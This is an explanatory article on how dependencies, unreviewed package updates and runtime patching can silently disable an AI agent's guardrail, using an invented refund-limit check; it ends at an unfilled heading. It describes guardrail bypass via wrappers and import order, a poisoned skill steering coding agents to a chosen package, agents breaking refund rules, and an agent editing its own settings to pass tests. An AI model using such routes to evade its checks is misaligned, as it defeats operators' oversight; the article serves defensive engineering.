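# How third-party dependencies and runtime patching can change AI guardrails without code review

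## What is a guardrail component, and which code decides what it does?

A guardrail is software that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can allow, change or block them. A bank might use one to remove account numbers from a chatbot's answers, and a software company to stop a coding assistant from deleting files. Guardrails are ordinary programs in most respects. Their owners write a small part and take the rest from free libraries, configuration files, classifier models trained by other companies, and network services.

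Companies usually control changes to their own code through code review, in which a second programmer approves or rejects each change before it goes into use. Borrowed code often doesn't go through this review. A guardrail's verdicts can therefore change while the file its owners reviewed stays the same. This can happen to any program, but people rely on a guardrail when something else in the system has gone wrong, so an unnoticed change to it can be harmful.

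### The path of a request

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A tool is a function the model can request, such as looking up an order or paying out a refund. The model only produces the request, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads it and runs the tool.

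Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's agent that a jacket arrived torn and asks for the money back. The request then passes through six steps:

1. Input check: a guardrail reads the customer's message and may block or alter it.
2. Model call: the harness sends the message to the language model, together with instructions and a list of tools.
3. Proposed action: the model answers with a structured request, for example a refund of 80 dollars on a given order.
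4. Action check: a guardrail examines the proposed refund.
5. Execution: the harness calls the payment service.
6. Output check: a guardrail reads the model's reply before the customer sees it.

The guardrail at step 4 is an action filter, which decides whether to allow an agent's proposed action, such as a payment or a shell command, before the harness carries it out. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the model proposes a refund or an account change and a separate program decides whether to admit it. Names for this check vary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) uses "pre-execution guardrail", while *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts checks on tool calls among output guardrails, since the model outputs the tool calls. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* uses "execution rails" for these checks in NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source library.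 NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* gives a similar order of steps to the one above, with added stages for filtering retrieved documents and steering the conversation.

Real systems do not always follow this order. In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents, input guardrails run at the same time as the model by default, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time a guardrail rejects the input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and it recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. A guardrail can judge only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, as *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) points out, and it may judge even those wrongly.

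Models do not reliably follow rules given in their instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test where a shop's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer pressed for a refund to a different account, agents running on frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. With a check in front of the refund tool, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

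Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran a similar test with refund amounts. They asked six models, ten times each, for an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars where a support agent's limit was 500. When the tool itself had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When a simulated version of their company's product enforced the limit, no refund above 500 dollars went through. This contrast overstates the limit's effect, because the models in the second setup had also received instructions for the support role, and only one attempt above 500 dollars reached the block. The limit also did not stop the agent, in nine trials, from paying out 500 dollars that the customer had not agreed to accept instead.

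### Libraries, packages and processes

A library is code written for other programs to use. A third-party library that a program needs is called a dependency, and it usually has dependencies of its own. OWASP's *Appendix A*, a glossary from a non-profit software security foundation, calls these transitive dependencies. The owners of a guardrail choose its direct dependencies, which bring in transitive dependencies the owners may never have heard of.

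Developers distribute libraries through package registries, which are collections that anyone can download from. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each published package is an archive file with a version number. Its contents may differ from the project's public source code, because somebody has to build the archive and upload it.

A program loads a library with an import statement. When the program first imports a module (a file of code), Python finds the module, creates it in memory and initialises it, which runs the library's own start-up code. The name in the import statement does not identify which package supplied the code. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that package names on PyPI must be unique, but several packages can provide the same import name. This often happens because other developers have taken over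 a copy of a library and changed it.

Once imported, the library is loaded into the same process as the rest of the program. A process is a running program and its memory. The operating system keeps processes apart, but it doesn't separate the libraries inside one. In Python and JavaScript, one library can even replace another's functions while the program runs, which is called runtime patching. This matters because many guardrails share a process with the agent. Toyoda and colleagues include NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaFirewall in this group, based on documentation.

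### The refund check

The shop in the running example lets its agent issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. A human employee handles anything above that. A programmer at the shop has written a ten-line action filter in Python:

```python
from shop_settings import settings      # the shop's own configuration
from amount_tools import parse_amount   # third-party library (invented name)

class ActionBlocked(Exception):
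    pass

def check_action(action):
    """Block any refund above the limit."""
    if action["type"] != "refund":
        return
    limit = settings["refund_limit"]
    amount = parse_amount(action["amount"])
    if amount > limit:
        raise ActionBlocked(
            f"{amount} is above the limit of {limit} dollars"
        )
```

The setting `refund_limit` holds the number 500. The library function `parse_amount` turns text such as "1,200" into a number. An exception, which the word `raise` sets off, is a signal that interrupts the normal course of a program. Another short function, the caller, runs the check and then the tool:

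```python
def handle(action):
    try:
        check_action(action)
    except ActionBlocked as reason:
        return f"Refused: {reason}"
    return tools[action["type"]](action)
```

If the model proposes a refund of 1,200 dollars, `check_action` raises `ActionBlocked`, `handle` returns a refusal, and the program never reaches the last line, where the payment would happen. For a refund of 80 dollars, `check_action` raises no exception, so `handle` treats the refund as approved. This design is common; OpenAI's toolkit also signals a block by raising an exception. Its drawback is that a check that does nothing lets every action through.

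When a guardrail breaks down, it fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it blocks the request. The refund check fails closed. If `parse_amount` crashes on a strange amount, it raises a kind of exception that `handle` does not catch, so no payment is made. If `handle` instead caught every exception, logged it and carried on, the same crash would let the refund through.

Guardrails in real products can fail open or fail closed. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a separate Guardrails library in which a guardrail that cannot run, for instance because its model name is mistyped, reports by default that it found nothing wrong. OpenAI labels this default "Fail-Safe", though it is usually called failing open. A stricter setting raises an exception instead. OpenAI's guide to human review advises developers to fail closed for sensitive cybersecurity work.

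### What shapes the verdict

Seven parts contribute to the answer the shop gets when it checks whether a refund may go ahead. The changes in the last column are invented, but all of them could happen by mistake.

| Part | Role in the refund check | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own source | The ten lines of `check_action` | `>` becomes `<` |
| Libraries in the same process | `parse_amount` turns text into a number | A new version takes the comma in "1,200" for a decimal point and returns 1.2 |
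| The code that calls it | `handle` runs the check first and stops on `ActionBlocked` | A new fast route for regular customers goes straight to the refund tool |
| Configuration | `settings` holds the limit | Someone types 5000 for 500 |
| Classifier model and prompt | None so far; a fuller version might ask a model whether the customer's reason fits the returns policy | The supplier replaces the model, or a colleague rewords the prompt |
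| Remote services | A configuration server may supply the limit | The server does not answer, and the program falls back on an old value |
| Language runtime | The Python interpreter carries out the comparison | Version 2 of Python would compare text with a number; version 3 raises an error |

A review of the ten lines covers only the first row. The reviewer can see that the function reads a limit and calls a parser, and may well ask about both, but the limit's value and the parser's code are in other files. The code that calls `check_action` is also in another file, so the reviewer can't tell from the ten lines whether anything in the shop still uses the function.

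The behaviour of commercial and open-source guardrails is defined in even more places. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library Configuration Overview* describes a main configuration file that determines which rails are active and which models they use. Prompts can go in a second file, conversation rules in others, and custom Python checks in another. One further Python file runs once at start-up. The custom checks most resemble `check_action`, but whether they take effect depends on the other files.

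Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta that labels messages safe or unsafe, judges a command by the words around it. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that the model's verdict on a command to erase a whole disk will therefore depend on the surrounding text, when the relevant fact is that nobody can undo the command. If an owner relies on such a model, its training determines part of the decision, and no reviewer can read that training line by line.

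Software producers increasingly publish a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated their guidance on these inventories in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the 2021 version expected producers to list only top-level dependencies, while the new one expects them to list all components, including transitive ones, with no minimum depth. Such an inventory would show that the shop uses `amount_tools`, but not that a refund decision depends on how that library reads a comma.

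### How a guardrail changes, and who changes it

The most direct way to alter a guardrail is to change its logic, the rule that the check applies. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample guardrail that is supposed to block requests for help with maths homework. In a copy from March 2026, the guardrail triggers when the answer to "is this maths homework?" is false, although the surrounding code is clearly written for a homework question to trigger it. A later guide has the same line with "true". This one-word difference reverses every verdict, and nothing else in the sample looks out of place. There is no sign that anyone ran the faulty version in a live product.

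In other cases the rule stays the same while its inputs or outputs change. The parser that turns 1,200 into 1.2 doesn't change the comparison, which correctly evaluates 1.2 as less than 500. If the payment service then reads the original text as 1,200, the customer receives 1,200 dollars. A wrong limit in the settings is also a changed input, though one could also call it a change of logic. The output is affected when a caller ignores the exception and makes a payment that the rule correctly blocked.

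The third possibility is that nothing calls the check any more. The fast route for regular customers is one example. Dependency injection, a design in which a component receives its parts from outside, can also cause this, because one line of setup can supply an empty check in place of the real one. A test that passes a 1,200-dollar refund directly to `check_action` would catch a reversed comparison, and it would catch the faulty parser if it used the same text and the same library version. But it would still pass if none of the shop's refunds reached the function, so catching that problem requires a test that sends a refund through the whole agent.

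Any of these alterations can have one of four causes. The first is an accident, such as a careless library update. The second is an outside attacker, who has to gain access, for example by taking over the account of a library's maintainer. The third is an insider, such as an employee with permission to change settings, who misuses legitimate access. The fourth is an AI agent with write access to its own environment, which lets it edit the files, settings or packages that its guardrails depend on.

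The code may look identical in all four cases. A parser that misreads commas lets the same refunds through whether its author made a mistake or was bribed. The cause matters for the defence because accidental flaws are not deliberately hidden, attackers try to hide theirs, and an insider may be the person who approves changes. The action filter is of little help in telling these cases apart. Chu sorts threats to agents into seven layers and claims to prove that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes cleaner boundaries between layers than most software has, but it applies well enough to the refund check, which examines refunds and cannot examine the package its parser came from.

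AI agents already write checks of this kind for other agents. In one run in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build customer-service agents, a coding agent wrote the file that holds a shop's identity and ownership checks. The code passed all ten of the agent's own tests but failed two-fifths of the tests the agent had not seen, on parts of the shop's policy that its own tests didn't cover. Those failures were accidental, and the agent was not building its own environment. An agent able to edit `shop_settings` could loosen the limit on its own refunds, perhaps only to make a failing test pass.

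## Why does code review miss changes that arrive in dependencies?

Code reviewers read diffs, which show the lines that a proposed change adds to or removes from a project's own files. A dependency's code isn't in those files. The shop's refund check uses `parse_amount` from `amount_tools`, a library downloaded from a registry, so the shop's repository, which holds its files and their history, contains the library's name but not its code. When the library's maintainers rewrite the parser, the shop's reviewers may see one changed line, and often they see no change at all.

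### From a version range to installed code

A project lists its direct dependencies in a project file, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript. Each entry has a name and usually a condition on the version. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, give some typical entries: `numpy==2.79` accepts a single version, `pandas<2.0` accepts anything below 2.0, and `requests` on its own accepts every version there is. The shop's file might contain this line:

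```
amount_tools>=2.1,<3
```

The programmer who wrote it wanted bug fixes to arrive without further work, and trusted the library's maintainers to save any incompatible change for version 3. That is a widespread convention, but no registry enforces it. An installer such as pip or npm then turns the line into code on a machine:

1. Resolution: the installer asks the registry which versions exist and picks one within the range, normally the newest. If version 2.2.0 came out last night, an installation today gets 2.2.0, while yesterday's got 2.1.4.
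2. Transitive packages: the installer resolves the chosen version's own dependencies in the same way, and continues until no package needs anything further.
3. Download: the installer fetches an archive for each chosen version.
4. Installation: it unpacks the archives into the folder where the program looks for its imports. Some packages also run a script of their own at this point.

The same project file can lead to different code. deps.dev's *One set of requirements, zillions of SBOMs* shows three installers, npm, yarn and pnpm, producing different but valid installations from one JavaScript project file. Anugerah and Martin-Jones make the more general point in *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs* that dependency resolution is not deterministic.

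npm has a further peculiarity. When two packages need different versions of the same library, it gives each its own copy instead of reporting a conflict, as *why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026) explains. Node, the program that runs the JavaScript, then loads whichever copy lies closest to the code that needs it. A JavaScript version of the shop could therefore check a refund with one copy of the parser and pay it with another that reads the amount differently.

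Very little of this passes in front of a reviewer:

| Event | What the shop's reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| A programmer adds `amount_tools` | One new line in the project file |
| A programmer raises the minimum version from 2.1 to 2.2 | One changed line |
| Version 2.2.0 comes out and falls within the existing range | Nothing |
| A package that `amount_tools` depends on gets a new version | Nothing |

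A lock file records the exact version of every package, so it makes the last two events visible, but the reviewer sees only a new version number and hash, not the package's changed code. An update from 2.1 to 2.2 might correct a spelling mistake in the documentation or replace the whole parser, and the changed line looks the same either way.

The reviewer could look up the library's changes separately, but *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a survey of Rust developers, found that developers are unlikely to do so before taking in an update. In 29 responses, developers cited the difficulty of reviewing every change in a dependency as a reason, and in 44 they described skimming an update for anything noteworthy. Developers also look harder at a project when they first add it than when they update it, so a library can pass a careful inspection and later change a good deal.

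Staying on an old version is also risky. Anugerah and Martin-Jones report that 13 per cent of downloads of Log4j, a Java logging library, were still of vulnerable versions in 2024, three years after a serious flaw was discovered in it. Owners who want the fixes have to accept code they haven't read.

### How much of an update has anyone reviewed?

If the maintainers of `amount_tools` review each other's changes, the shop can rely partly on their work. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how often such review happens. They built a tool called Depdive, which compares two versions of a package and tries to trace each difference to a reviewed change in the public repository.

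Depdive downloads both versions from the registry and finds the repository through the link in the package's metadata. In the repository, it looks for the commit (a recorded set of changes) that maintainers tagged as the source of each release. It then compares the diff between the two packages with the diff between the two tagged commits. Depdive separately reports what Imtiaz and Williams call phantom files, which are in the new package but missing from the repository, and phantom lines, which are changed lines that appear only in the package diff. For every other changed line, it searches the repository's history for the commit that made the change and checks GitHub, the site that hosts most of these repositories, for signs of a review.

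Any one of four signs is enough:

- someone reviewed the change with GitHub's own review tool;
- one account proposed the change and a different account merged it into the project;
- one account wrote the commit and a different account committed it;
- a record shows a review in one of two outside tools, Gerrit or Prow.

Code review coverage is the share of the traceable changes that passed such a check:

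> coverage = changed lines in reviewed commits ÷ changed lines traceable to any commit

If an update has 100 traceable changed lines and 60 of them belong to reviewed commits, its coverage is 60 per cent. The calculation excludes phantom files and lines, so an update could reach 100 per cent and still contain a file of unknown origin.

Imtiaz and Williams selected 33,895 recent updates, up to ten for each of the thousand most downloaded packages in each of four registries, from data collected in the second half of 2021. Depdive could trace 24,944 of them.

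| Registry | Updates traced | Updates with a file absent from the repository | Median coverage | Packages with every update fully reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 6,326 | 1.9% | 42.9% | 11.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 7,178 | 34.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | 6,089 | 34.3% | 52.7% | 20.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5,351 | 6.0% | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| All four | 24,944 | 20.1% | 27.2% | 9.0% |

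Of the updates, 52.5 per cent were partly reviewed, 36.5 per cent had no review, and 11.0 per cent had a review for every traceable line. Review coverage tended to be either very high or very low. Imtiaz and Williams attribute the low coverage to small projects, where maintainers review outsiders' contributions but merge their own changes without review.

Depdive can overstate how much code was reviewed. It counts a change as reviewed if an account other than the author's merged it, even if that account's owner read none of it. Nearly a third of the commits it accepted as reviewed qualified because a different account merged them. A dishonest maintainer could also open a second account and approve their own work.

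In other respects, Depdive is strict. It misses reviews done by email or in a company's internal system, and it counts changes to documentation and configuration files, which many projects do not review. Some maintainers objected to this when Imtiaz and Williams sent them the results for their own packages. Of the 96 who answered, 49.0 per cent agreed fully with the analysis and 34.4 per cent agreed partly. Eight said they were the only maintainer, so nobody else could review their changes. But only 12.5 per cent said they always require a review, close to the 9.0 per cent that Depdive found.

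The npm figures are the least reliable. Many JavaScript projects write their source in a related language, usually TypeScript, and publish the compiled JavaScript. Depdive cannot trace compiled code back to its source, so for some packages it could assess little beyond the project file. This doesn't fully explain the low coverage, because the median was still only 6.1 per cent among npm updates with no phantom files or lines. Depdive also failed on about a quarter of the selected updates across the four registries, mostly because the repository had no tag for the release. Projects that don't tag their releases may well review less of their code than those that do.

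Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on recent releases. Habits may have changed in the five years since, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the current size of the problem.

### Why a clean repository does not vouch for the package

Suppose the shop's programmer reads the whole public repository of `amount_tools` and finds that the comma handling is correct. The shop will still run the archive from PyPI. Neither PyPI nor npm requires an upload to match a public repository, so anyone with the upload credentials can publish an archive made from other files. The harmful 2026 releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, had no matching tag in the project's repository.

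A missing tag proves little by itself. In Imtiaz and Williams's sample, 17.0 per cent of updates had none, in most cases presumably because the maintainers hadn't bothered to add one. Phantom files also prove little by themselves, since most have innocent explanations. On npm, 89.4 per cent of them were JavaScript or closely related files, probably produced by translation. On PyPI, nearly half were machine-generated C and C++ header files, and 7.4 per cent were compiled binaries. Python libraries such as TensorFlow, which runs machine-learning models, have a C++ core that reaches users only in compiled form. A guardrail that relies on a classifier model is likely to need such a library, and a reviewer can't read the compiled part.

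Phantom files are thus too common for their presence alone to be a useful warning. Their sudden appearance is more informative, because about half of the packages with phantom files had them in only some of their updates. Imtiaz and Williams advise users to inspect the new files by hand when a package includes phantom files for the first time. They suspect that many phantom files are accidental, such as a developer's local files uploaded by mistake.

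Even finding the right repository can be difficult. *PyRadar* (2024), a study of more than four million PyPI releases, could retrieve a repository link from the metadata for 72.1 per cent of them. It also compared the files in packages with those in repositories and found that a mismatch helps to expose a wrong link. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on reproducible packages, calls this a plausibility check. The check can reveal a link to an unrelated project, but it can't confirm that the package came from the linked source, because a package with all the expected files and one altered line in the parser would still pass. Maintainers have been able to attach signed statements about a package's source and build since 2023 on npm and since late 2024 on PyPI. These statements address the gap for the packages that have them.

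### When an AI coding tool picks the package

Coding agents increasingly write the line in the project file that names a dependency, and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that others can review and merge. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans in popular GitHub projects. The agents made 53,277 changes to dependencies, of which 45 per cent were additions. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46 per cent of the time, compared with 1.64 per cent for humans. In 86.58 per cent of the cases where agents chose a flawed version, a fixed version already existed.

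The difference is small, and the agents and humans may have been working on different tasks. Across all their changes, though, the agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while the humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Tests would not have caught these dependencies, because a program with a vulnerable library usually still works.

It is less clear how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang used the same collection of pull requests and found that only 1.3 per cent added a dependency. They counted 2,128 new dependencies, while the percentages from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000. Twist and Zhang left out lock files and looked at four languages instead of seven package ecosystems, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that agents stated a version for 75.0 per cent of the packages they added, so a quarter of the new entries allow any version the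 registry offers.

Language models also recommend packages that do not exist, which becomes dangerous when somebody registers an invented name and publishes malicious code under it. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts and gave them to four models. Averaged over several kinds of prompt, between 33 and 53 per cent of the packages were invented, depending on the model. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini invented 8.36 per cent of its Python packages when given the plain question, and 37.09 per cent when the prompt explicitly asked for a package. The models also recommended existing packages that their owners had marked as abandoned (between 2.6 and 4.7 per cent).

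Those models are now old, and part of the high average comes from PHP, where the models often gave only half of a two-part name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five frontier models on Python and JavaScript and checked the names against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the package mentions were invented. All five models invented the same 104 names, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess what to register. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and someone registered another with malware after the test.

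The choice of package can also come from outside the model. Coding agents load standing instructions from text files, often called skills, which developers download and share much like libraries. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered a skill to favour a package they had chosen, then gave five openly available models ordinary Python tasks. The package appeared in 21 to 100 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A plain, unrefined recommendation in the skill had an effect between 2 and 88 per cent of the time. Of the eight scanner set-ups tested, two rated the altered skills malicious, one reported a low risk and five found nothing.

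Liu and colleagues' experiment ended once the code was generated. They did not test commercial agents or measure whether a developer would notice the strange name and refuse to install the package. The effect disappeared when the skill no longer contained the package's name in recognisable form, which suggests that a reviewer could find the name by reading the skill. This requires the team to review the file as part of its software, and a team could easily mistake it for documentation.

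A package can affect the shop's refund limit even if the agent added it for an unrelated task. If an agent adds a package for drawing sales charts, the package's code may load into the same process as `check_action`. The reviewer sees a new line with a plausible name in a pull request about charts, and has no obvious reason to think about the refund limit.

### Are popular packages safer?

A package's popularity does not ensure that its changes are reviewed before release. The Depdive study covered only the most downloaded packages, and 29.7 per cent of them had no reviewed changes in any of the updates studied, more than three times the share with complete review. Developers often argue that one of a popular package's many users would notice a bad change, and the study tests part of that argument. Download counts are also a poor measure of attention, because automated builds fetch the same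 package repeatedly without anyone looking at it.

Some popular packages are also well reviewed. Imtiaz and Williams found that packages from large organisations such as Google and Amazon's cloud division were likely to have full review coverage in every update. NumPy, a numerical library that much of Python's scientific software uses, had high but incomplete coverage. The shop would learn more from a package's review record than from its number of downloads.

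The coverage figures don't measure what happens after a release, when users may still find a problem. Whether they do depends on the kind of change. If a widely used parser began to misread commas, thousands of programs would produce wrong totals and users would quickly complain, though perhaps after the shop had already installed the new version. If a change affects only one program, users of other programs have nothing to complain about. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in event-stream, a JavaScript library with over three million downloads a week. The library acquired a new dependency that stole Bitcoin when it ran inside one particular wallet application and worked as advertised everywhere else.

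## How can one library change another library's guardrail while the program runs?

A charting package that runs in the same process as the shop's refund check can change the check directly, without touching the parser or anything else the check uses. Python allows this because a function's name is separate from the function. When Python loads the file that holds the check, it creates the function in memory and makes the name `check_action` refer to it. Other code in the process can later make the name refer to something else.

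Suppose the check is in a file called `refund_guard.py`. Python normally loads the file once per process, and every other file that imports it gets the same copy. Any library in the process can run this line:

```python
refund_guard.check_action = another_function
```

A caller that now looks up `refund_guard.check_action` gets `another_function`. Python gives no warning because assigning a function to a name is a routine operation.

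Programmers can patch a running program by replacing a function, so that the original no longer runs, or by wrapping it, so that a new function receives each call and passes it on to the original. A wrapper can change what goes into the original and what comes out, or just write a line in a log. Both techniques also work on methods, the functions that belong to a class of objects. A new method on a class normally applies to every object of that class, including those created earlier.

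JavaScript works much the same way. In the older of its two module systems, each module offers its functions as properties of an ordinary object, and any importer can assign a new function to a property. The newer system doesn't let importers do this, although tools can still substitute a module while Node loads it. A library can also replace built-in functions for the whole program, including `JSON.parse`, which turns text into data. npm may install several copies of one library, so a patch to one copy can leave the others unchanged.

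### How a tracing library lets a refund through

Suppose refunds at the shop have become slow. The operations staff install a tracing library, which records how long each function takes and whether it fails. This library, with the invented name `trace_tools`, wraps every function in the files that the staff list, and they list `refund_guard.py`. For the refund check, its work comes down to this:

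```python
def traced(original):
    def wrapper(action):
        start = time.time()
        try:
            return original(action)
        except Exception as error:
            log.warning("%s failed: %s", original.__name__, error)
        finally:
            log.info("took %.3f seconds", time.time() - start)
    return wrapper

refund_guard.check_action = traced(refund_guard.check_action)
```

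The library's author forgot the line that raises the exception again after the wrapper logs it. The wrapper therefore returns normally, and the caller never receives the exception.

With many functions, somebody would soon notice the mistake. A caller that expects a number and gets nothing will usually crash. But `check_action` also returns nothing when it approves a refund, and `handle` treats the absence of an exception as approval. If a customer now asks for 900 dollars, the calls run as follows:

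| Step | Without the tracer | With the tracer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `handle` calls `check_action` | `handle` calls `check_action`, which now refers to the wrapper |
| 2 | The check compares 900 with 500 and raises `ActionBlocked` | The wrapper calls the original check, which compares 900 with 500 and raises `ActionBlocked` |
| 3 | `handle` catches the exception | The wrapper catches the exception, logs it and returns |
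| 4 | `handle` returns a refusal | `handle` sees no exception and calls the payment tool |
| Result | The shop pays nothing | The customer receives 900 dollars |

The check reaches the correct decision both times. With the tracer, the log contains the line "check_action failed: 900 is above the limit of 500 dollars", so an employee who reads it could reasonably conclude that the shop refused the refund.

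The shop has a test for this case:

```python
def test_large_refund_is_blocked():
    with pytest.raises(ActionBlocked):
        check_action({"type": "refund", "amount": "900"})
```

The test passes if the check raises `ActionBlocked`. It runs on a programmer's laptop and on the server that tests each proposed change. Neither starts the tracer, since nobody needs timings there, so `check_action` still refers to the original function and the test passes. On the live server, the wrapper would catch the exception and the test would fail. To find the fault, the shop has to test the whole path through `handle`, as with a check that nothing calls, and also start the test process exactly as the live one starts.

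The shop could have stopped this refund by having `check_action` return `True` for every action it approved and having `handle` pay only after receiving `True`. `handle` would then have treated the wrapper's empty result as a refusal. Refunds within the limit would still go through, because the wrapper returns the original function's result when there is no exception. This design protects the shop against wrappers that drop the result, but a wrapper that always returned `True` would still approve every action.

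### Why the order of imports matters

The accident also depends on when the tracer starts. If the file that contains `handle` uses `from refund_guard import check_action`, Python copies the reference once, when it runs that line. If the file instead uses `import refund_guard` and calls `refund_guard.check_action(action)`, Python looks up `check_action` at every call.

| How the caller gets the check | Tracer starts before the import | Tracer starts after the import |
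|---|---|---|
| `from refund_guard import check_action` | Caller uses the wrapper | Caller uses the original |
| `import refund_guard`, then `refund_guard.check_action(action)` | Caller uses the wrapper | Caller uses the wrapper |

The shop's `handle` calls `check_action` by its short name, so it probably uses the first form. If so, the 900-dollar refund goes through only if the tracer starts early. Makers of patching tools therefore usually tell users to load the tool before anything else. The documentation for gevent, a Python library that replaces the standard networking functions with its own, includes this advice.

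Moving one import line can therefore switch the guardrail on or off. A reviewer would see the moved line but could easily mistake it for tidying. Many teams also use a program to sort their imports alphabetically.

Python 3.15 can change the order without any edit to the code. The Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*, which gives 9 October 2026 as the release date, describes lazy imports, which delay loading a module until the program first uses it. Programmers can mark individual imports as lazy, and an operator can make all imports lazy with a command-line option or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program.

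Suppose the shop's main program imports the agent before it starts the tracer. With ordinary imports, the agent copies the original check before the tracer wraps it, and the shop refuses the 900-dollar refund. If an operator makes all imports lazy to speed up the start, the agent fetches the check only when the first refund request arrives. By then the check's name refers to the wrapper, so the shop pays. This example is invented, but the result follows from the documentation's description of the feature.

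When several tools wrap the same function, the last wrapper applied receives the call first. If a guardrail wraps the payment tool and the faulty tracer then wraps the guardrail, the tracer catches the guardrail's exception before it reaches the caller. If the order is reversed, the exception reaches the caller and the block works. Neither tool's author can tell from their own code which order a customer will have.

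### Why the files on disk still match

Runtime patching changes the program's memory but not its files. So the hash of `refund_guard.py`, a short code computed from the file's contents, would be the same before and after the tracer starts. The patch disappears when the process ends, and the tracer applies it again at the next start.

The lock file doesn't reveal the patch either. It lists `trace_tools` with a version and a hash, and the installed package matches both because the library's maintainers published it with the faulty wrapper. A hash can confirm that each file is the one the shop meant to install, but it can't detect a fault that comes from the two libraries running together.

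Even looking at the function inside the running program can mislead. Python's standard library has a helper for writing wrappers that copies the original function's name and description onto the wrapper, which keeps error messages readable, and stores a link to the original. If a programmer uses Python's `inspect` module to get the source of a function wrapped this way, the module follows the link and returns the original's source. For the refund check, that would be the same ten lines the reviewer approved.

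### Why programmers patch running code

Most runtime patching is useful and deliberate. Monitoring tools wrap the client libraries that send requests to language models to record how long each request took, how much text it used and what it cost, so the application's programmers don't have to edit every place where they call a model. A guardrail can work the same way, by wrapping the client so that each request passes through a check. A company that banned patching might have to remove this kind of guardrail along with its monitoring.

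Tests rely on patching too. When the shop tests its refund code, the test replaces the payment tool with a stand-in, called a test double, that records the call without paying anyone. Python's standard library includes a tool that installs a test double and restores the original after the test. Somebody testing only the payment step might also replace `check_action` with a function that does nothing. If the test doesn't restore the original, later tests in the same process run without the guardrail.

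Urgent fixes are another reason. If `amount_tools` misreads commas and its maintainers need two weeks to publish a correction, the shop can replace `parse_amount` with its own corrected function at start-up. The replacement needs a removal date, because it will still override the library's parser after version 2.3 improves that parser in other ways. The lock file will then list version 2.3, even though the shop isn't running that version's parser.

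Under a complete ban, the shop would therefore lose its monitoring, many of its tests and a quick way to repair other people's code. The ban would also be hard to enforce in Python, where patching is an ordinary assignment. A rule that covers only the guardrail's own functions would disrupt much less, because few tools have a good reason to change them.

### The semantic-types case

Thieves have used wrapping to change someone else's library. *Monkey-Patched PyPI Packages Use Transitive Dependencies to Steal Solana Private Keys* (Boychenko, 2025) describes six Python packages by one publisher, aimed at programmers who work with the cryptocurrency Solana. Boychenko works for Socket, which sells tools for detecting harmful packages. One package, semantic-types, contained the harmful code. The other five, including solana-keypair and solana-trading-bot, brought it in as a dependency.

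When semantic-types loaded, it wrapped several methods in solders, a legitimate Solana library, without needing to change any of that library's files. These methods create key pairs, which include the private key that controls the money in a wallet. The wrapped methods still returned a valid key pair, so programs kept working, but they also sent an encrypted copy of the private key to the attacker.

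The publisher uploaded harmless versions of semantic-types and solana-trading-bot on 22 December 2024, then added harmful code to semantic-types in version 0.1.5 on 26 January 2025. After that, a fresh installation of any package that accepted semantic-types 0.1.2 or later would bring in the harmful code.

The six packages had more than 25,900 downloads in total and were still on PyPI when Boychenko published the findings in May 2025. The number of victims is unknown. Boychenko writes that the code ran as soon as someone installed one of the packages. This is probably imprecise, because the harmful code was in the package's initialisation file, which runs when a program imports something from the package, according to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco.

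The solders case is evidence that a transitive package can alter another library's security-critical methods, and that somebody has done it for money. It involved cryptocurrency keys, not guardrails. The wrappers copied a secret and left the methods' results unchanged, while an attack on the refund check would have to change a result. The tracing accident shows that the same technique can do that.

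### Code that runs before the program starts

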